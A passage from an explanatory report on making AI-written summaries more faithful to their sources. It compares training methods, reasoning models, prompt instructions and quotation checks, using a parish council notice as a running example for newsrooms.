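One printed example shows how uneven the improvement can be. In a chat, Robert agrees to pick up balloons for a party and asks Pam to text him the shop's address. The baseline summary wrongly says that Robert provided the address. After unlikelihood training, the summary correctly says that he asked for it. After task vector negation, it falsely says that Pam gave him the address and that she wanted help with the shopping, cooking and cleaning.

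GPT-4o both marked the errors and scored the results, so the models may partly have learned to produce summaries that GPT-4o scores highly. AlignScore, which is independent of GPT-4o, also rose for this model on all three collections. BARTScore, another automatic measure, mostly fell, but the researchers suspect it is a poor measure for models trained to lower the probability of certain words.

This approach should work for unknown subjects because the training discourages unsupported details in general. The largest gains in the table are on SAMSum, whose chats are between made-up people, although its baseline score also left the most room for improvement. A newsroom that saved its editors' deletions would already have the kind of marked errors this training needs, so it wouldn't need GPT-4o to find them.

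### Reasoning before writing

Many current models can reason at length before they answer. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, tested whether this makes summaries more faithful, using 100 documents from each of eight collections. They gave GPT-4.1 a plain prompt and eight prompts that were more elaborate, such as ones asking it to plan the summary or revise a draft. They also gave the plain prompt to three reasoning models (o1, o3 and GPT-5).

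GPT-5 had the highest average on both automatic measures of faithfulness. In a smaller comparison of five systems, people rated its summaries 4.42 for faithfulness, compared with 3.98 for GPT-4.1 when it first extracted key sentences and then wrote from them. G-Eval, a GPT-4o-style automatic judging method that the span-level study also used, barely distinguished the five systems, scoring them all between 4.96 and 4.99.

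But GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in more than its reasoning. When the researchers made GPT-5 reason more, its faithfulness scores fell. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear trend. Its AlignScore on scientific papers was 0.88 with a reasoning budget of 0, 0.98 with 256 and 0.75 with 1,024. A newsroom therefore has good reason to choose a more capable model, but not to pay for its highest reasoning setting.

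The elaborate prompts didn't reliably help GPT-4.1 either. When it revised a draft or chose among several, its summaries were more like the human-written ones but tended to be less faithful than those from the plain prompt. Splitting a document into parts caused a different problem, the loss of qualifications. An article on cutting vegetables recommended pieces two to three inches long for cooking, but the summary built from the parts recommended that length for every use. A summary of a council meeting could lose the condition attached to an approval in the same way.

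Yuan and Zhang suggest that too much reasoning leads a model to fill gaps creatively. A notice that gives no reason for a decision has such a gap. None of their datasets tests little-known subjects separately, so the results don't show whether a model that reasons for longer would detect that no reason is given or make one up, such as parking.

### Instructions and format

Telling a model to be faithful isn't enough. In the span-level study, researchers prompted four models to write summaries "as consistent with the source text as possible", but even the most faithful, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote many unfaithful ones. More specific instructions can help a little. Lee and colleagues told models to follow the passage even if it contradicted their prior knowledge, which raised the average score on one set of altered passages from 56.9 to 60.3.

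Permission to leave something out has a similarly limited effect, and models in the tests by Belem and colleagues often ignored it. A form might work better, because it gives the model something to write in place of a guess:

- Proposer: Cllr Pettifer (first name not stated)
- Decision: object to the application
- Reason: not stated

A published summary could then say that the notice gives no reason, which is true and tells a reporter what to ask the clerk.

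Asking for a shorter summary removes the pressure to pad, but a short summary isn't necessarily faithful. In the human ratings reported by Yuan and Zhang, GPT-5 was the least concise of the five systems but scored well above the most concise one for faithfulness. The most concise system wrote from extracted sentences and sometimes left out an essential step. For the Little Aldersby notice, a limit of 30 or 40 words would leave room for the decision and the deadline for comments without encouraging the model to add background.

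A newsroom can also require a quotation from the source for every claim. A text search can confirm that each quotation appears in the source, and an editor can judge whether it supports the claim.

| Claim | Quotation the model might give | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pettifer proposed the objection | "Cllr Pettifer proposed that the council object" | Supported |
| Pettifer's first name is Margaret | None that contains "Margaret" | An editor can see the gap |
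| The committee approved the conversion | "The committee voted in favour of the motion" | Genuine, but misleading |

The method exposes additions better than contradictions, because a model that misreads a sentence can still quote it accurately. Yuan and Zhang tested a related prompt that linked each summary sentence to supporting sentences in the document. They averaged its results with those of three other prompts that also gave the model extra material, and the group ranked in the middle for faithfulness. This average is weak evidence about citations, and it doesn't measure how much time quotations save an editor.

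### Knowledge that a summary needs

A model needs some prior knowledge to summarize the notice. It has to know that "Cllr" means councillor and that a vote for Pettifer's motion is a vote against the conversion. A method that removed this knowledge might keep "Margaret" out of the summary but lead the model to report that the conversion was approved, which is a more serious error. In MemoReason, models read invented versions of famous stories less accurately than the originals, which suggests that familiarity helps with reading.

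The objection is strongest against knowledgeless models, because their training masks the names of laws and organizations as well as people. Suppose a notice says that a builder has applied under section 73 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990. Such an application seeks to change the conditions of an existing permission. An ordinary model may have learned this in training, but a knowledgeless one would get only a label in place of the Act's name, and its summary might describe a plan for a new building.

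General understanding survived the masking. A knowledgeless model with 1 billion parameters averaged 65.8 on a set of language tests, compared with 64.4 for its ordinary counterpart, though it did worse at telling apart different meanings of a word. Cohen and colleagues also found improvements on common-sense questions. None of these tests covers planning law or committee procedure, where much of the necessary knowledge is attached to names.

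The objection applies less to the other methods. Context-aware decoding still lets the model use all its knowledge to interpret the source, although it can lower the probability of a correct word that the model would have predicted without the source. Training against marked errors discourages unsupported words without removing facts. Masking only people's names leaves the Act visible.

A newsroom can also supply the background knowledge the model needs, as Locunity does before each meeting. For Little Aldersby, a page of notes could explain the abbreviations, list the councillors' full names, including Pettifer's real first name, and say that the district makes the final decision. An editor could then check the summary against both the notes and the notice. Someone would have to keep the list up to date, or summaries could describe people like Sury Khatri as still in office years after they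 left.
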